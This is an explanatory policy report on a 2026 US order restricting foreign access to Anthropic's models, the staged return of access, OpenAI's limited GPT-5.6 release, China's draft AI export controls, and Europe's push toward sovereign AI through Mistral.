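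### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that certain exports need a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that such letters are private and fairly common in the chip trade. Chip-trade letters usually concern particular customers in China, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world.

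Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 law lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation lets the department require a license for anything that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The worry about military intelligence is plausible for a model that finds software flaws, but it hardly explains a rule that also covered Canadians and Germans.

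The letter also treated using a model as an export, which was new. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If the department's reading of the law holds up, the department could cut foreigners off from any American AI service by sending a letter.

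Geoblocking couldn't have satisfied the order, because it filters users by location rather than nationality. Blocking every address outside the United States would have let in foreigners living there and locked out Americans abroad. Company accounts are harder still to screen, because employees of several nationalities may share one. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to check anyone's documents. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that all customers shared one cloud service, which made a global shutoff the easiest way to comply.

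### Approved customers first

On June 26 the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Approving whole organizations avoided having to check each person's nationality. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Mythos 5 took longer than Fable 5 to reach foreign users. On July 8 it was still open only to some American organizations, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). A European power company that wanted to use it to find flaws in its own systems therefore had to wait longer than a European programmer who wanted Fable 5.

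Anthropic made concessions to get the controls lifted. It promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also trained a new filter that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found. The filter also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests and passes them to the older Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 came back slightly less useful to some programmers.

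Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to limit initial access to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on June 26. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

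In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI called the limit a short-term step toward a broad release and said it should not become "the long-term default". By mid-July GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was competing with Fable 5 for subscribers (Willison 2026, *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*), so most customers probably waited two or three weeks. Americans waited too, so the delay alone did not put other countries behind the United States. Approval lists could put them behind if the lists favored American companies, as the one for Mythos 5 did.

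### What China's draft would change

China was tightening control over its AI before the American order. In April it told Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders. Over the following months, commerce ministry officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models, both closed and open. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that the limits might apply only to future models. Two of them said Chinese officials were deeply worried that the United States might use Mythos against China.

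The October 16 draft is narrower than some of the options officials had discussed. It adds 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be banned from export outright. The banned AI technologies include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defense or core government work. Foreign customers were unlikely to get these technologies even without a ban.

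The restricted category matters more for diffusion, because companies could still export those technologies but would need approval. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), the draft targets the highest-ranked models. The effect on foreign customers would depend on how they use those models. The table compares the draft with a ban like Italy's on DeepSeek's app.

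| How a foreign company uses a Chinese model | China's draft | A ban on the app abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Through the maker's website or app | Exempt | Blocked |
| By running weights that are already public | Exempt | Unaffected |
| By running a new, restricted model on servers abroad | Needs approval, with simpler licensing for open-source releases | Unaffected |

The draft and the foreign bans therefore restrict different routes to the models. If officials refused approval for the best new models, European companies that run Chinese weights on local servers would have only older models, or services they distrust or can't legally use.

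The exemption for websites and APIs makes sense if China mainly wants to keep its technology from rivals. A customer who sends questions to a model in Hangzhou never receives the model, and the Chinese company still gets paid. The ministry also says it wants to prevent misuse, such as writing malicious software. The exemption suits that goal less well, although a company can monitor its API customers and cut off any who misuse a model.

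Officials may apply the rules leniently. AsiaOne reports that the ministry expects most AI technologies to remain freely exportable, and that Chinese companies running their own computing centers abroad would get simpler licensing. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since October 16. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that six days later, an account affiliated with Chinese state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. Those registrations are a good sign for foreign users but weak evidence of how officials would treat a model they considered dangerous.

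Public comments closed on November 15, and there was no sign of a final list by early December. The draft has therefore not yet kept any publicly known model from foreigners.

### What Europe did

European politicians protested within days of the June order. The European Commission warned that measures against risky AI "should not be discriminatory against partners". Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Liberals in the European Parliament demanded faster investment in research and computing. Politicians as different as Gabriel Attal, a French centrist, and Geert Wilders, of the Dutch far right, called for European AI sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers, according to Shamir's *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most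 Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic after the US restricted access to AI (Abdullahi, 2026). Hosting the models in Vienna would not have helped in June, because the US order covered foreigners wherever the models ran. Moving the company to Europe would have meant exporting the models, which also required a license.

The Decoder reports that some European researchers want huge joint investment in European models, while others think Europe can't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the order regardless of its promises to customers. An agreement with the US government might work better, and Europe has some bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips.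 But a government that thinks its security is at stake may break an agreement, and Europe would then have no model to fall back on.

There is little sign so far that the June order has prompted new public spending. The EU's AI Factories, a program of publicly funded computing centers, began before the order. The clearest commitment since then came from customers of France's Mistral, the strongest European developer. In August, ASML and four French or Spanish-based companies and institutions signed multi-year agreements to buy computing capacity from Mistral, according to Enterprise DNA's *Mistral locks five European anchor customers into a 1GW sovereign-compute build*. One of them, Caisse des Dépôts, is a French state-owned financial institution, so some of this money is public.

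These commitments are stronger evidence than speeches, but they are promises to buy capacity, much of which Mistral still has to build. ASML was already Mistral's largest shareholder, so its support is not a sign of a customer leaving an American supplier. Before the order, ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* had described Mistral's concrete industrial contracts as sparse, so five signatures are a real change. The order's contribution is harder to judge, because negotiations of this size often take months and may have begun before it.

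Mistral was growing quickly anyway. *$100B sovereign AI boom*, by the investment research firm Sacra, puts Mistral's annual recurring revenue at $400 million in January 2026, about 20 times the figure a year earlier. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had warned since 2025 against depending on AI that another country could switch off. The Next Web reports that the shutdown led corporate buyers to take his warning seriously.

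Mistral's models protect against a shutdown. Mistral says most of its customers run them in their own data centers or cloud environments, so a letter to the company would not switch them off. But the five strongest open-weight models in September were all Chinese. September was only three months after the order, and a laboratory needs longer than that to get chips, train a model and release it, so the lack of a European frontier model doesn't show that the investment has failed.

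### Delay, or a push to build?

Withholding a model could delay frontier capability in countries that can't make their own. It could also persuade them to build one or buy one from someone else, which would shorten later delays. Both can happen at once, because a country may spend years behind while its laboratories catch up.

China is the best support for the idea that withholding a model leads others to build their own. After Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, said China needed its own Mythos. About five months later, Zhipu had a model that was comparably good at building exploits. But China already had several strong laboratories, and they would have worked on cybersecurity anyway. Few other countries could build a comparable model.

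Europe had less reason to switch in June than the speeches suggest. Only two models became unavailable, and most developers who lost Fable 5 moved to Opus 4.8 with no measurable loss of output. OpenAI and Google also kept selling to Europe, so Mistral got no protected market. Similarly, India's TikTok ban gave Indian video apps little protection while Instagram and YouTube remained available.

A company may save money by paying for a backup model without switching to it. Suppose AI saves a European company €10 million a year, and each year there is a 10% chance that it loses its American model for two months. Without a substitute, its expected loss would be about €170,000 a year (€10 million × 2/12 × 10%). Switching completely to a European model that saves 10% less would cost it €1 million a year. The company should keep a second model ready if that costs less than €170,000 a year, but use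 the better one until it loses access. If many companies in a country did this, the country's access would be more secure, but its domestic developers would earn much less than they would from full-time customers.

The calculation changes if the company expects to lose every American supplier for good. Russia is the closest example. OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve it, and businesses there use Yandex's models and Chinese ones. There is no comparable evidence that European customers moved to Chinese suppliers after June. Many of them distrust Chinese models too, and China's draft gives them reason to doubt that the newest ones will always be available.

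The effect of withholding models depends mainly on how long they are withheld. Suppose American companies release a new best model every two months and other countries get each one three weeks late. Those countries would be behind about a third of the time, and by less than four days on average over the whole period. If the delay were six months, they would always be behind, by five months on average. Open-weight models currently trail closed ones by less than that, about three to four months.

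On these assumptions, Chinese open-weight models would become the better choice once the wait for American ones reached four or five months, provided that China still allowed its companies to publish their best weights. The waits for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were far shorter, so most countries were better off waiting.
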